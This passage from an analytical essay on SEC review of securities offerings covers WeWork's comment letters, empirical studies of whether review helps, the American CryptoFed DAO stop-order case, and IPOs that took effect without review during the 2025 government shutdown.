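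WeWork often answered a request for more information by deleting the passage that had prompted it. This can be legitimate, since a company need not publish an illustration of its economics, but it can also leave investors knowing less. The staff accepted the deletion of the occupancy illustration, although they had asked for the real occupancy rates and Skadden gave none in its reply. They did not accept the deletions that hid the leases and the loan condition.

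All 13 comments in the second letter follow up on nine of the original 37. The staff did not raise the other 28 again, either because WeWork had changed the text or because the staff accepted its explanation. WeWork had answered them in less than a week.

### The chief executive's dealings

Adam Neumann, WeWork's co-founder and chief executive, controlled a majority of the votes and did a great deal of business with the company. The staff asked WeWork to begin the prospectus section on these dealings with a chart of every transaction involving him. WeWork refused, arguing that the transactions were too complex to summarise and that a chart might lead investors to miss important facts. The staff did not repeat the request.

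The staff had more success with a statement that Neumann had sold no shares since October 2017. It was incomplete because he had raised money from his shares in other ways, such as borrowing against them, and WeWork revised it. The staff also asked which provisions in the company's charter would let him take business opportunities for himself, and WeWork updated that section too.

Another comment concerned $5.9 million of partnership interests that WeWork had issued to a company of Neumann's for rights to the trademark "we". The staff asked how many units WeWork had issued and told it to disclose that Neumann controlled the recipient. They did not ask whether the price was fair or why WeWork should pay its chief executive for the trademark. WeWork replied that it had unwound the deal.

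The staff could ask such pointed questions because WeWork had disclosed the transactions. All their comments about Neumann respond to something in the filing. If an AI-controlled issuer concealed the system's role, the staff would have no disclosure of that role to question.

### What investors found for themselves

Investors could find fault with WeWork without the comment letters. One day after the public filing, CFA Institute's *Nine Cursory Observations about WeWork* (2019) pointed out that Neumann was also one of the company's landlords and that WeWork owed his entities at least $237 million in future payments. The company had lent him $365 million in April at 2.89 percent interest, and his name appeared 169 times in the prospectus.

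By 6 September, Fortune (2019) reported widespread scepticism about the trademark payment and the share classes that kept control with insiders. It also cited a report that WeWork might cut its valuation by more than half. The company postponed the IPO on 17 September, Neumann left as chief executive a week later, and WeWork withdrew the filing on 30 September, according to *WeWork's $47 Billion IPO Collapse in Six Weeks*, a timeline on the job-preparation site IB Interview Questions. The offering failed because too few investors wanted the shares at a price the company would accept, not because the staff blocked it.

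Outsiders identified the worst governance problems within a day, and public pressure probably did more than the staff's comment to reverse the trademark deal. This seems to support the view that the market can do the job without the SEC, but the outsiders were reading a document that the staff had been discussing with WeWork for months. Cravath mentions "various communications and meetings" over that period in its letter. Without the earlier letters, outsiders can't tell how many of the revealing passages WeWork would have written unprompted.

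WeWork was also famous, and private investors had valued it at tens of billions of dollars. Journalists and analysts competed to read its prospectus. A small issuer raising $10 million may have no outside reader as thorough as the SEC's reviewers.

### How reviewers work

Each of the staff's letters to WeWork listed as contacts two accountants and two lawyers from the Division's Office of Telecommunications, although the company rented out office space. According to the SEC's guide, reviewers concentrate on important disclosures that appear to break a rule or are materially unclear.

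The letters show that the staff did this mostly by close reading. They compared pages with one another and noticed, for example, that WeWork called its contracts "non-cancelable" on page 69 but warned of cancellations on page 38. They also checked the text against the rules and looked for claims without supporting figures. In addition, they spoke to the company by telephone.

The reviewers did not act as investigators. In the legible comments, they never asked for a bank statement, a visit to a building or an interview with a customer. They asked WeWork to confirm that the members quoted in the prospectus had consented, Skadden replied that the members had, and the staff did not pursue the question further. At the end of their first letter, the staff reminded WeWork that the company and its management remain responsible for the accuracy of their disclosures, whatever the staff do.

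This method works well on a document that contradicts itself or leaves out something obvious, but poorly on one that is complete, consistent and untrue. Later cases show that such frauds have passed review. AI drafting could probably remove many contradictions like those that gave WeWork trouble.

### How many comments an issuer can expect

Platt, drawing on earlier studies, says the staff raise 40 to 60 distinct issues in the average first letter, but other counts are lower. Audit Analytics' *SEC's Focus in IPO Comment Letters* found that the average number of comments had fallen to 20 by early 2018. A Deloitte sample of 50 IPOs completed in the year to July 2025 averaged 22 comments in the first letter, according to McKenna and Usvyatsky's article in The Dig. SpaceX received 56 comments.

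Some of the gap may come from the counting method, because a single numbered comment can raise several issues. WeWork's comment on contribution margin contained four objections, and another asked for five pieces of information about a share-based pay scheme. The reviews in Platt's studies may also be older. WeWork's 37 comments are not directly comparable with any of these averages because the staff had already reviewed the company's confidential drafts.

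The most common accounting topic in the Audit Analytics sample was the value of shares that companies had granted to employees before the IPO. In 2016, 66 percent of the companies received a comment about it. A company that undervalues these shares understates what it pays its staff, and an IPO at a much higher price a few weeks later makes the valuation look doubtful. WeWork's lawyers wrote a separate eight-page letter on the subject, arguing among other things that the earlier valuations had allowed for the chance that the IPO would never happen.

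### What the studies found

Researchers have tried to measure whether SEC review does any good. In *Information Revelation Through Regulatory Process*, Lowry, Michaely and Volkova (2016) analysed the letters that the SEC and companies exchanged before IPOs, including an average of 3.8 staff letters per IPO. They sorted the text into topics with a statistical model and measured how much the texts differed from one another. They found that companies added disclosure on the specific topics the staff had raised.

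The published version, *Information Revealed through the Regulatory Process*, reports that the staff's main concern was revenue recognition, meaning when a company counts a sale as income. Investors did not discover these problems on their own. When the staff were more concerned about revenue, existing shareholders sold more of their stock, the shares performed worse after the IPO, and the company was more likely to withdraw its offering.

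This is probably the best evidence that reviewers notice things that matter. The weak returns are harder to interpret. They suggest that the staff had identified real problems, but also that buyers paid too much even after the company expanded its disclosure. The letters were still secret when those buyers invested.

Li and Liu studied how comment letters affect the offering price. According to Alpha Architect's *The oversight role of regulators* (2018), 473 of the 659 IPOs in their sample received letters, with an average of seven each. Companies that received letters revised their prices during the waiting period. Schmidtke (2020), in *Essays in Finance*, also found that greater SEC concern usually goes with a lower price, and he cites this study and the one by Lowry and colleagues as finding the same.

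Schmidtke also studied what happens when reviewers are busy. He estimated how many urgent filings each SEC industry office had under review each day, then compared comments and IPO prices in busy and quiet periods. Busy offices made as many comments in their first letters as quiet ones, but more of those comments closely resembled ones they had recently sent to other companies. They tended to reply faster, and there was some evidence that they made fewer comments in later letters. The link between the number of initial comments and changes in the price was also much weaker in busy periods.

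Companies reviewed by busy offices had more underpricing, meaning a larger gap between the price IPO investors paid and the usually higher price at which the shares ended their first day of trading. Schmidtke's explanation is that a hurried review produces less information, so investors have to find out more for themselves and want a lower price in return. Another possible explanation is that SEC offices are busy when the IPO market is hot and first-day gains are large anyway. Measuring each office's workload separately makes this less of a concern, because one office can be overloaded while another is quiet, but it does not rule it out.

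*An examination of SEC revenue recognition comments and IPO earnings management* looked at whether the staff direct their questions at the right companies. It estimated statistically how far each company had manipulated its revenue before going public. Companies with higher estimates received more comments about revenue, so the staff seem able, to some extent, to pick out suspicious accounts from the filing alone.

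### The argument over whether review is worth it

Platt reads the research much less favourably. He says studies have found no convincing evidence that review makes IPO investors better informed, and that staff comments reduce neither underpricing nor later class actions. Lowry and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with his first claim. His second is a fair challenge, since better disclosure should leave investors with fewer unpleasant surprises to sue over.

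His explanation is that an IPO already has plenty of people looking for problems. Underwriters, auditors and lawyers have reputations to protect, and large investors can refuse to buy. Companies also risk being sued, and Platt cites a study in which 10 to 20 percent faced a class action after their IPO. He accepts that staff review adds value to public companies' annual and quarterly reports, because private parties have less reason to examine those closely.

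Platt also cites research suggesting that former SEC lawyers get better results for their clients, and that companies receive fewer and milder comments when their auditor is a firm where the SEC reviewer used to work. He thinks the process mainly benefits the professionals who charge for guiding companies through it.

The studies of underpricing and lawsuits share a weakness. The staff write more comments to companies with more problems, and those companies are also more likely to disappoint investors later. Review could therefore prevent many lawsuits and still show no benefit in a comparison with companies that received few comments, unless the researchers had fully accounted for each company's initial risk.

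Deterrence is even harder to measure. Some people who would be willing to publish a false prospectus may never file one because they expect government accountants to question it. Other issuers read published comment letters and correct their drafts before the staff see them. A study of filed offerings cannot count the first group and will record the second as companies that needed little review, so the staff will appear to accomplish less as deterrence becomes more effective.

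Fear of lawsuits could deter many of the same people, as Platt would point out. But it works best against issuers with money to lose and officers a court can reach, and would do less to deter a shell company with no assets and nominee directors. For such an issuer, the staff's questions may be one of the few obstacles before the sale, even though the staff would rely on the issuer for the answers.

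Review can also deter honest companies, which now have other ways to raise money, as Platt notes. Those companies do not appear in a sample of IPOs either, so the available studies cannot show whether review deters more frauds than sound businesses.

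## An issuer that said it had no managers: American CryptoFed DAO

In 2021, the founders of American CryptoFed DAO LLC, a small Wyoming organisation that had applied to register two digital tokens as securities, told SEC staff that it had no accounts and no managers. WeWork's lawyers had argued with the staff in 2019 about how to present the company's accounts and its chief executive's dealings. The CryptoFed dispute lasted more than four years, and the SEC dropped it without a final ruling. Before then, an SEC judge considered the founders' argument, and the Commission used several formal powers that most issuers never encounter.

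### The organisation and its tokens

A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a group that makes decisions by a vote of the people who hold its digital tokens. It carries out those decisions through smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. In 2021, Wyoming began letting DAOs register as a kind of limited liability company. American CryptoFed filed its articles on 1 July, the day the law took effect, as administrative law judge Carol Fox Foelak noted in *Initial Decision* (2023). SEC enforcement lawyers alleged that it had succeeded an ordinary corporation founded that February. The founders denied this in American CryptoFed's *Respondent's Answer* (2022), where they described a DAO that was "operated by smart contracts with No Management" and had no revenue, costs or assets.

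American CryptoFed DAO planned to create a monetary system without inflation, deflation or transaction costs. People would pay for goods with a token called the Ducat, and holders of a second token, the Locke, would vote on how the system worked. The registration statement named three organisers: Marian Orr, who was chief executive until January 2022; Scott Moeller, who became president and chief executive; and Xiaomeng Zhou, the chief operating officer.

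The organisation's only member was MShift, a company that Moeller and Zhou also ran. The SEC lawyers Bruckmann, Carney and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Division of Enforcement's Brief in Opposition to Respondent American CryptoFed's Petition* that the plan was to issue ten trillion Locke tokens, give MShift a quarter of them and raise the price to ten cents each. MShift's share would then be worth $250 billion.

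### Two filings and a serious deficiencies letter

On 16 September 2021, American CryptoFed filed a Form 10, which registers a class of securities under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and commits the issuer to regular reporting. A Form 10 does not register a sale, so the next day the organisation filed a Form S-1 to register the offer and sale of both tokens. The S-1 included the usual delaying amendment, but a Form 10 takes effect automatically after 60 days, which in this case meant 15 November, according to the law firm Proskauer's *SEC Halts DAO's Registration of Two Stable Tokens as Securities*.

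The founders intended to grant Locke tokens to more than 500 people on Form S-8 once the Form 10 took effect. Companies use Form S-8 to offer securities to employees through benefit plans. The enforcement lawyers alleged that nobody could legally distribute the tokens that way, according to the SEC's *Registration of Two Digital Tokens Halted* (2021).

On 4 October, Erin Purnell of the Division of Corporation Finance and a colleague spoke by phone with Moeller and Zhou for nearly an hour. Purnell told them that both filings needed audited accounts, even if the accounts showed only that the organisation had no assets or liabilities. The S-1 would also need a lawyer's opinion before the SEC would declare it effective. The staff would not review the filings further until they received the accounts.

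The staff sent two letters on 8 October. One listed the faults in the Form 10, most of which the S-1 shared. The other was a serious deficiencies letter about the S-1. Staff send such a letter when a filing is too incomplete to review, and they pause the review until the issuer amends the filing. Under a policy announced in the SEC's *Division to Release through EDGAR Serious Deficiencies Letters* (2018), the staff publish these letters within ten calendar days, whereas they publish ordinary comment letters only after the review ends.

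American CryptoFed learned within three weeks that its S-1 could not proceed as written. On 12 October, it replied to Purnell and all five commissioners. It objected that the staff wanted information "which does not exist and will never exist", and suggested that Congress had probably not designed the securities laws for a system like its own. It asked the SEC to let the Form 10 take effect, to continue reviewing the S-1, or to declare that it had no jurisdiction. The staff tried to arrange more calls, but the founders would only communicate in writing. Zhou later explained that he was not a native English speaker and that the founders wanted a written record.

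The staff never answered the 12 October letter in writing. Moeller and Zhou's appeal brief to the Commission, *Respondent American CryptoFed DAO LLC's Brief in Support of Petition for Review* (2023), quoted Foelak acknowledging at the hearing that the two had repeatedly asked seven questions "and never got an answer". The SEC's lawyers replied that the letter had supplied none of the missing information and deserved no response. They were right that the letter lacked this information, but a short written reply in 2021 would have removed one of the founders' better complaints.

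### The examination and the refused withdrawal

As 15 November approached, the SEC's Division of Enforcement, which investigates and prosecutes violations, asked the organisation whether it would withdraw the Form 10, and it declined. On 9 November, the Commission ordered an examination of the S-1 under Section 8(e) of the Securities Act. The next day, it suspended the Form 10 and opened a separate case about it.

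Section 8(e) lets the SEC examine an issuer's registration to decide whether to issue a stop order. Such an examination goes well beyond ordinary staff review. In American CryptoFed's case, enforcement lawyers subpoenaed documents and questioned Moeller under oath. An issuer's failure to cooperate is a separate ground for a stop order. The SEC did not publish the examination order, and American CryptoFed learned of it only seven months later.

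In December 2021, the founders asked the Commission to lift its suspension of the Form 10. SEC rules call for a prompt answer to this kind of motion, but by August 2023 the Commission still had not ruled. Moeller and Zhou argued that the delay forced them to act. The SEC's lawyers blamed the delay on the founders, who had rejected an offer to speed up the case and had filed so many repetitive motions that the Commission restricted their filings.

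On 30 May 2022, Moeller wrote that the organisation would start distributing Locke tokens in the third quarter. If the SEC objected, he wanted a cease-and-desist order with an analysis proving that the tokens were securities. Enforcement lawyers replied on 3 June that he appeared to be announcing a wilful violation of Section 5, and told him about the examination. Three days later, the organisation asked to withdraw the S-1, arguing that its tokens were not securities.

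The Commission refused the withdrawal request on 17 June, citing Moeller's plan to go ahead without an effective registration statement. The founders objected that the Supreme Court had recognised a right to withdraw in *Jones v. SEC* (1936). Bruckmann and colleagues pointed out that Jones had given up his offering, while American CryptoFed still intended to distribute its tokens. They also cited a 1961 appeals court decision that issuers have no absolute right to withdraw.

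In three letters between 27 October and 6 November 2022, the founders told the SEC's enforcement lawyers that they would remove the delaying amendment once the SEC had run out of legal arguments for keeping it, and that they were "close to that critical moment". Removing the amendment would have allowed the S-1 to take effect too. The founders later described the letters as a promise to wait, but the SEC's lawyers read them as a threat. On 18 November, the SEC (2022) announced that it had begun proceedings to decide whether to issue a stop order.

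### What a stop order does

Section 8(d) allows the SEC, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, to suspend a registration statement that contains a material falsehood or omits a material fact that the rules require. The SEC does not have to prove that anyone bought the securities or lost money. If the issuer corrects the filing, the SEC must lift the suspension.

A stop order can also block other ways of raising money. Bruckmann and colleagues explain that it disqualifies an issuer from certain exemptions under Regulation D, which covers private sales, and Regulation A, which covers smaller public offerings. An issuer that withdraws its filing in time keeps access to those exemptions. An issuer that files a seriously defective S-1 and refuses to fix it can therefore have fewer options than if it had never filed.

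Moeller and Zhou argued that the SEC should have used Section 8(b) of the statute instead of Section 8(d). Section 8(b) specifically covers registration statements that are incomplete on their face, as theirs plainly was, and they relied on the principle that a specific provision should prevail over a general one. The SEC's lawyers summarised the argument as "our Registration Statement is so materially deficient you cannot stop it".

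The ten-day deadline for notice under Section 8(b) passed on 27 September 2021, a week before SEC staff first discussed the filing with the founders by phone. On the founders' reading, the SEC could not have blocked the filing after that deadline, even though it was obviously incomplete.

Foelak rejected the argument because Congress used the word "may" in both provisions and gave neither priority. She had already relied on *Red Bank Oil Co.*, a 1945 Commission decision, to reject a related claim that Sections 8(d) and 8(e) apply only after a registration statement takes effect. In that decision, the Commission reasoned that Congress limited Section 8(b) to the period before effectiveness but allowed action under Section 8(d) "at any time". It called waiting for a false statement to take effect "utterly repugnant to the objectives of the Act".

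The founders replied that *Red Bank* was about hidden falsehoods, not gaps that anyone could see. They also said nothing was about to take effect, because their delaying amendment was still in place. The first argument reasonably distinguishes the older case. The second is weak, because they had written three times that they planned to remove the amendment.

### What was missing, and the founders' explanations

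The hearing took five days between December 2022 and January 2023. Moeller and Zhou represented the organisation themselves, testified, and introduced more than 250 exhibits, while the SEC's lawyers introduced 20. There was little dispute about what the S-1 lacked. The table compares the founders' explanations with the evidence that Bruckmann, Carney and colleagues used against them in *Division of Enforcement's Proposed Findings and Brief in Support* (2023) and a later brief.

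| Missing from the S-1 | The founders' explanation | The SEC lawyers' evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Audited accounts | The organisation had no assets, debts or income | Intellectual property licensed from MShift, a website, $25,000 in membership dues and a $150,000 salary for Orr |
| Lawyer's opinion on the securities | No law firm was involved in the filing | Moeller admitted that it was missing |
| Full details of managers' pay | A DAO has no management | The founders had set aside Locke tokens for Moeller and Zhou |
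| Table of insiders' and large owners' holdings | A DAO has no hierarchy or directors | Zhou could grant himself and Moeller up to 20 percent of all Locke tokens |
| Material contracts | A DAO has no hierarchy or directors | The organisation had agreements with MShift but did not file them |

The S-1 was also misleading about the business, according to the SEC's lawyers. It described the Ducat as if people were already using it to price goods and make payments, but the founders had not written the software that merchants would need. Moeller testified that they had not spoken to any exchange about listing the tokens. The plan to auction Locke tokens was still at what they called the "brainstorming stage". The S-1 also did not disclose that MShift, which paid the organisation's bills, no longer had any employees or revenue.

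The founders' argument about the accounts was easier to answer. Purnell and her superior, Justin Dobbie, testified that new companies without assets or revenue still submit audited accounts. An independent accountant can check whether a balance sheet is really empty, and the table suggests why this one needed checking. Zhou argued that the expenses did not count because MShift paid them. But neither he nor Moeller was an accountant, and they contradicted each other under oath about whether the organisation followed US accounting rules.

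They had tried to hire only one audit firm, which turned them down, citing a lack of guidance from the SEC. On 18 January 2023, more than 15 months after Purnell's call, Zhou offered to hire an accountant if the SEC agreed to accept accounts showing only zeros. The SEC's lawyers objected that an auditor cannot be independent if the client has chosen the result in advance.

If token holders made every decision by vote, American CryptoFed would have no chief executive and no executive salary to report. But the founders conceded in a brief after the hearing that decentralisation could not begin until they had distributed the Locke tokens. When they filed the S-1, there were no token holders to vote. Moeller and Zhou could each sign any document for the organisation, and the SEC's lawyers argued that they had complete control of it. The two men told Foelak that they called themselves officers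 only to deal with the SEC.

An organisation without managers would still have much to disclose, such as who wrote its rules, who can change them, and who receives the money. American CryptoFed's early investors would have had particular reason to want this information, since Zhou could decide how many tokens to give himself.

### Foelak's decision

Foelak, an SEC employee whose decisions the five commissioners can review, ruled for a stop order on 17 May 2023. She held that the missing accounts and legal opinion alone justified it. She also found the explanations about pay, holdings and contracts unconvincing, because the evidence showed that the organisers had compensation or would receive it, and that material contracts existed.

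The founders said they sincerely believed the requirements did not apply to them. Foelak held that this would be no defence even if true. Section 8(d) concerns the document's contents, and a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important in deciding whether to buy. Omitting the accounts in good faith still deprives investors of that information. The precedents she cited date from 1937 to 1948 and involve two mining companies and an oil syndicate.

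The founders also claimed that they had not received fair notice of what the SEC wanted. Foelak replied that the regulations listed the required contents and that the staff had told the founders specifically what was missing. The founders also complained of a "Catch 22", in which the SEC treats crypto tokens as unregistered securities but makes them impossible to register. Foelak considered this complaint irrelevant to the gaps in their S-1 and better suited to a petition to change the rules.

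Foelak found one of the enforcement lawyers' allegations unproven. They had charged that the S-1 was misleading because it listed the tokens as securities on one page and denied that they were securities on another. She reasoned that the document explained the apparent contradiction by describing the tokens as "utility tokens". On appeal, the SEC's lawyers argued that one of the two statements had to be false.

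Her finding on cooperation was also mixed. American CryptoFed had received a subpoena with 15 requests and produced no documents. Zhou admitted at the hearing that he had deliberately withheld the names of outside contributors, saying "we don't want to get them into trouble". Foelak called the refusal to produce documents a failure to cooperate, but thought Moeller's partial answers under oath mitigated it. She also thought the founders' preference for written communication was somewhat justified. The omissions already supported a stop order, so she did not need to decide whether the lack of cooperation was enough on its own.

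Her leniency on this point may be hard to rely on. Bruckmann and colleagues cited earlier decisions that found issuers had failed to cooperate even though they produced some of what the SEC wanted. They argued that Moeller's incomplete testimony had made matters worse.

### Withdrawal without a ruling

The stop order never became final, because Moeller and Zhou asked the commissioners to review it. While that appeal was pending, the separate Form 10 case continued. The organisation had tried to withdraw that form in July 2022, and even the enforcement lawyers agreed the case was now moot. In June 2023, the Commission nevertheless decided the withdrawal needed its approval. Two commissioners dissented.

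On 2 February 2026, the Commission reversed both of its earlier decisions. Its *Order Dismissing Proceedings* (2026) allowed the organisation to withdraw the S-1, recognised the 2022 withdrawal of the Form 10 and dismissed the two cases. The Commission cited changes in crypto policy, including a new law on stablecoins and the work of its Crypto Task Force. It expressed no view on the merits of either side's arguments.

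The order therefore did not vindicate the founders. Its main reason, apart from the changes in crypto policy, was that no statute, rule or staff guidance had prevented the organisation from withdrawing a Form 10 that had not yet taken effect. Neither reason suggests that an issuer may leave out its accounts. Foelak's decision does not bind the Commission, but the rule she applied dates back to at least 1937, when the Commission suspended the registration statement of Queensboro Gold Mines because it lacked fully audited accounts.

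Even after the dismissal, a Wyoming judge barred American CryptoFed on 6 March 2026 from issuing Locke tokens without first registering them under state securities law, according to the Wyoming Secretary of State's *Secretary of State Applauds Wyoming District Court's Decision Granting Summary Judgment* (2026). The crypto exchange bitbank's *CryptoFed、LockeトークンのSEC登録に前進*, citing The Crypto Times, reported that American CryptoFed had then held talks with the SEC's Crypto Task Force and filed a new Form 10, which could take effect on 17 August. American CryptoFed withdrew that form on 3 August and had still not issued any Locke tokens, according to WorldPing's *The crypto project trying to replace the US banking system just pulled*, a summary of a CryptoSlate report.

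### How close the comparison is

Moeller and Zhou spoke for American CryptoFed throughout. They wrote its letters, answered the subpoenas and testified, so the case does not show how the SEC would deal with an organisation that had nobody to question. It does suggest that an AI-controlled issuer would need people who could explain its decisions under oath. Moeller could not always do this. Testifying on the first two days of the hearing, he told the questioner more than sixty times to "talk to Zhou", and Foelak concluded that he had no independent understanding of many questions about the organisation. A comment letter would probably not have revealed this, because Zhou could have drafted the reply for Moeller to sign.

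The case also differs from an ordinary share offering because the tokens' legal status was in dispute. Much of the founders' correspondence demanded proof that Ducat and Locke were securities, and the Commission eventually dismissed the case because crypto policy had changed. A company selling ordinary shares could not have raised that dispute, and the policy change would not have helped it. The enforcement lawyers argued that they did not have to prove the tokens were securities, because the SEC could issue a stop order even if an issuer used an S-1 to register refrigerators and left out the accounts. Foelak did not decide whether the tokens were securities.

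The S-1 was also so incomplete that the staff never began a full review. Because the financial statements were missing, the staff did not have to decide what an issuer with audited financial statements, a legal opinion and no human managers should disclose about its management.

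## Offerings that took effect without review: the 2025 government shutdown

A lapse in federal funding left the SEC with almost nobody to review filings or declare them effective from 1 October to 12 November 2025. With the SEC chairman's encouragement, issuers made more than a hundred filings that they intended to take effect without a delaying amendment. American CryptoFed's founders had threatened in 2022 to remove their own delaying amendment and let their registration statement take effect against the SEC's wishes.

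About 90 percent of the SEC's staff were on furlough, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s ‘Make IPOs Great Again’ Plan Hits Shutdown Stumbling Block* (2025). Some companies waited, including Unilever, which on 21 October postponed the separation of its Magnum ice cream business because nobody could review the filing. Others used the 20-day route under Section 8(a) of the Securities Act.

### How the October guidance solved the pricing problem

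At first, issuers using this route had to risk committing to an exact price, because Rule 430A covers only statements that the SEC declares effective. On 9 October, after discussions with several law firms, the Division of Corporation Finance said that issuers could use the rule during the shutdown even if their statements took effect automatically. Lynn (2025), in *Government Shutdown Registration Statements*, counted this among the shutdown's surprises for securities lawyers.

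Suppose a company expects to sell its shares for between $14 and $16. Before 9 October, it would have had to choose one price, say $15. If weak demand then led it to cut the price to $13, it would have had to amend the statement and wait another 20 days. Under the new guidance, it could file the range and set the final price later, anywhere from 20 percent below the range to 20 percent above it, or roughly $11 to $19.

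Davis Polk's *IPOs and other public offerings during the government shutdown* (2025), a law firm's memo to clients, sets out the quickest timetable. On day 1, the company publicly files a registration statement with a price range and without the delaying amendment. The 15-day notice period and the 20-day waiting period run at the same time, so the roadshow can start on day 16 and the statement takes effect on day 20. The company can price its shares that day or at any time in the next 15 business days.

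The 20-day route is hardly faster than an ordinary IPO, measured from the public filing. SpaceX and Anthropic, which the staff reviewed, priced 22 and 23 days after filing publicly. The route saves a lot of time only if the issuer also skips the confidential review that comes first, and very few IPO companies were willing to do that even during the shutdown.

The route also made it awkward to report important news during the 20 days, because amending the registration statement would restart the wait. Davis Polk suggested putting the news in a separate written notice filed with the SEC, and then in the final prospectus, but this worked only if the news did not conflict with the registration statement. A company that might want to sell more shares than planned was better off registering an extra 20 percent at the start and paying the higher fee.

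### MapLight's offering

MapLight Therapeutics, a California company developing drugs for brain and nervous system disorders, was the first operating business to complete an IPO during the shutdown. It had filed publicly on 19 September, when the SEC was still open. Ervine (2025), in *IPO Prices After Registration Statement Effective Under 8(a)*, took this as a sign that the staff had few or no comments left.

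On 6 October, MapLight filed an amendment that replaced the delaying amendment with the wording in Rule 473(b), which states that the registration statement will take effect under Section 8(a). The SEC had not yet changed its guidance on Rule 430A, so the company had to give an exact price. It said it would reconsider if the government reopened before the 20 days ended.

MapLight's prospectus also warned investors that, because the company used this route, it might have to correct the document after the sale and send buyers a new version, or a stop order might prevent it from using the registration statement at all. Either event could cause the share price to fall and lead to lawsuits.

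MapLight's statement took effect on 25 October, according to *Your Post-Shutdown IPO Roadmap* (Dunshee, 2025), a running account from Cooley, the law firm that advised the company. MapLight had announced 26 October, but Davis Polk counts the day of filing as day 1, which gives the earlier date. MapLight sold its shares at $17, and they began trading on Nasdaq on 27 October, 38 days after the public filing. It raised $258.9 million, including proceeds from a private sale at the same time. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins welcomed the listing and said companies were "using the method Congress originally intended".

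Navan, a travel software company that Cooley also advised, followed on 30 October with a $923 million IPO. It was the first company to use the new guidance and market its shares with a price range.

### Who used the 20-day route

*Taking the Plunge* (Wang, Pinnamaneni and Bee, 2025), by three lawyers at Cleary Gottlieb, found the Rule 473(b) wording in 132 registration statements filed between 1 October and 6 November on Form S-1 or its foreign equivalent, Form F-1. Most issuers that filed on these forms in that period kept the usual delaying paragraph.

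| Type of offering | Filings | Who sells the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Resale | 51 | Investors who bought them privately |
| Traditional IPO | 30 | A company going public, through underwriters |
| Blank-cheque company IPO | 20 | A company with no business, raising cash to buy one |
| Follow-on | 10 | A company that is already public |
| Direct listing | 2 | Existing holders, without a traditional underwritten sale |
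| Other | 19 | Various, including companies selling gradually to one investor |

About 73 percent of the 132 were amendments to statements already on file, so many of these issuers may have dealt with at least one round of staff comments. The other 36 were new filings, though some of those could have followed a confidential draft that the staff had read before the shutdown.

Wang and colleagues report that the companies going ahead with IPOs and direct listings had mostly made significant progress in SEC review before government funding lapsed. They were generally small, and many operated in niche markets. In late October, Davis Polk knew of no IPO team that was comfortable launching with many SEC comments outstanding or without review.

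Most of the filings that nobody at the SEC had examined were therefore probably among the 61 resales and follow-ons. Most of these offerings came from companies that already published regular reports, and SEC staff often choose not to review such filings even in normal times. For the IPOs, the shutdown usually cut off only the end of the review. These IPOs show that a company can go public without the SEC's final clearance, but they are poor evidence of what happens when a company goes public with no SEC scrutiny at all.

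Issuers had been much more cautious in the previous long shutdown, from December 2018 to January 2019. Wang and colleagues found only 23 filings with the automatic wording then, and knew of none that took effect. According to Ervine, most of the companies that had removed their delaying amendments put them back when the SEC reopened. The 2025 shutdown was longer, at 43 days compared with about 35, but the change to Rule 430A probably mattered more, because issuers no longer had to risk setting a price in advance.

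### What happened when the staff returned

Reviewers went back to work on 13 November and found more than 900 registration statements waiting. The same day, the Division published nine questions and answers, which Dunshee reproduces. Statements without a delaying amendment would still take effect after 20 days, and issuers that had left out the price during the shutdown could keep doing so. A statement filed on 6 November could take effect around 25 November, almost two weeks after the reviewers returned. An issuer that did not want to wait could put the delaying amendment back and ask for acceleration.

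The staff handled the other filings in the order they had arrived. Companies told before the shutdown that they would not be reviewed could request effectiveness immediately. Dunshee expected the staff to return quickly to sending first comments within 27 to 30 days while they worked through the backlog. By the following spring, SpaceX, a large issuer, saw no sign of a queue and received its first letter 25 days after submitting its draft.

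SEC staff could still question companies that had used the 20-day route after their registration statements took effect. The October guidance warned that the staff might ask an issuer to amend its statement, and Davis Polk noted that the staff could also comment on the issuer's next quarterly or annual report. A correction after the IPO could attract plaintiffs' lawyers if the share price had fallen. The firm thought this risk was low for a company that had carefully addressed all the staff's comments.

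Wang and colleagues counted filings, so their figures don't measure whether buyers were harmed. A fair test would compare later corrections, stop orders and lawsuits at companies whose offerings took effect without staff clearance with those at similar companies that the staff had cleared. Most of the IPO companies were already well advanced in review, so even this test would mainly measure the value of the last round or two of comments.

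### Why the route is rare in normal times

Issuers can lawfully use the 20-day route at any time, and the staff's relief on Rule 430A addressed only one of their reasons for avoiding it. Davis Polk says issuers rarely remove the delaying amendment because the SEC could respond with a stop order if it has not finished its review. During the shutdown, the SEC could not review the filing, so an issuer had an innocent explanation for going ahead. When the SEC is operating normally, the staff would infer from the same step that the issuer does not intend to wait for their questions or, worse, that it has seen them and does not want to answer.

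The stock exchanges can also refuse to list the shares. Nasdaq announced on 1 October that it would generally list a company that had cleared all the SEC's comments. It would consider a company with outstanding comments only in limited cases, and might ask the company's lawyers and auditor to state that they believed the comments had been fully addressed. It generally would not list a company that had not substantially completed the comment process before the shutdown. The New York Stock Exchange had published similar rules in 2019.

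Auditors were another possible obstacle. An IPO needs the auditor's consent to use its audit report, and Davis Polk was unsure whether auditors would consent when SEC staff had barely begun their review. The firm also doubted that auditors would give the assurance Nasdaq wanted, and saw no reason for Nasdaq to demand it because auditors already accept liability for their reports.

Underwriters had a more immediate worry that the government would reopen during the roadshow and the staff would send comments, leaving them to sell shares with a prospectus that the SEC had just questioned. Stacie Aarestad, a lawyer at Foley Hoag, told Bloomberg Government that companies and underwriters find it difficult to "get comfortable with the disclosure" when the review process is unfinished. They can be liable for misstatements however a registration statement takes effect, but a completed review gives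 them some reassurance that they have not missed an obvious problem.

These obstacles matter most to a company that wants a large, underwritten IPO and an exchange listing. A small issuer that sells unlisted shares itself, at a fixed price, does not need Rule 430A, an underwriter or Nasdaq's approval. It still needs an auditor, risks a stop order and lawsuits, and currently usually has to satisfy state regulators. If the SEC adopts its proposal to override state registration, such an issuer could sell to the public without any government official reviewing its prospectus first. This route would be easier for an AI-controlled issuer than an exchange listing, but it would attract fewer buyers.

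### The argument over making review optional

Atkins's request for ideas on modernising IPOs gave critics of staff review a chance to propose making the shutdown arrangement permanent. Platt presents his opt-out as a way to do this, since his change to Rule 430A would let any issuer leave out the price, as Navan did. His model for ending staff review altogether is the SEC's decision in November 2025 to scale back its role in disputes over shareholder proposals.

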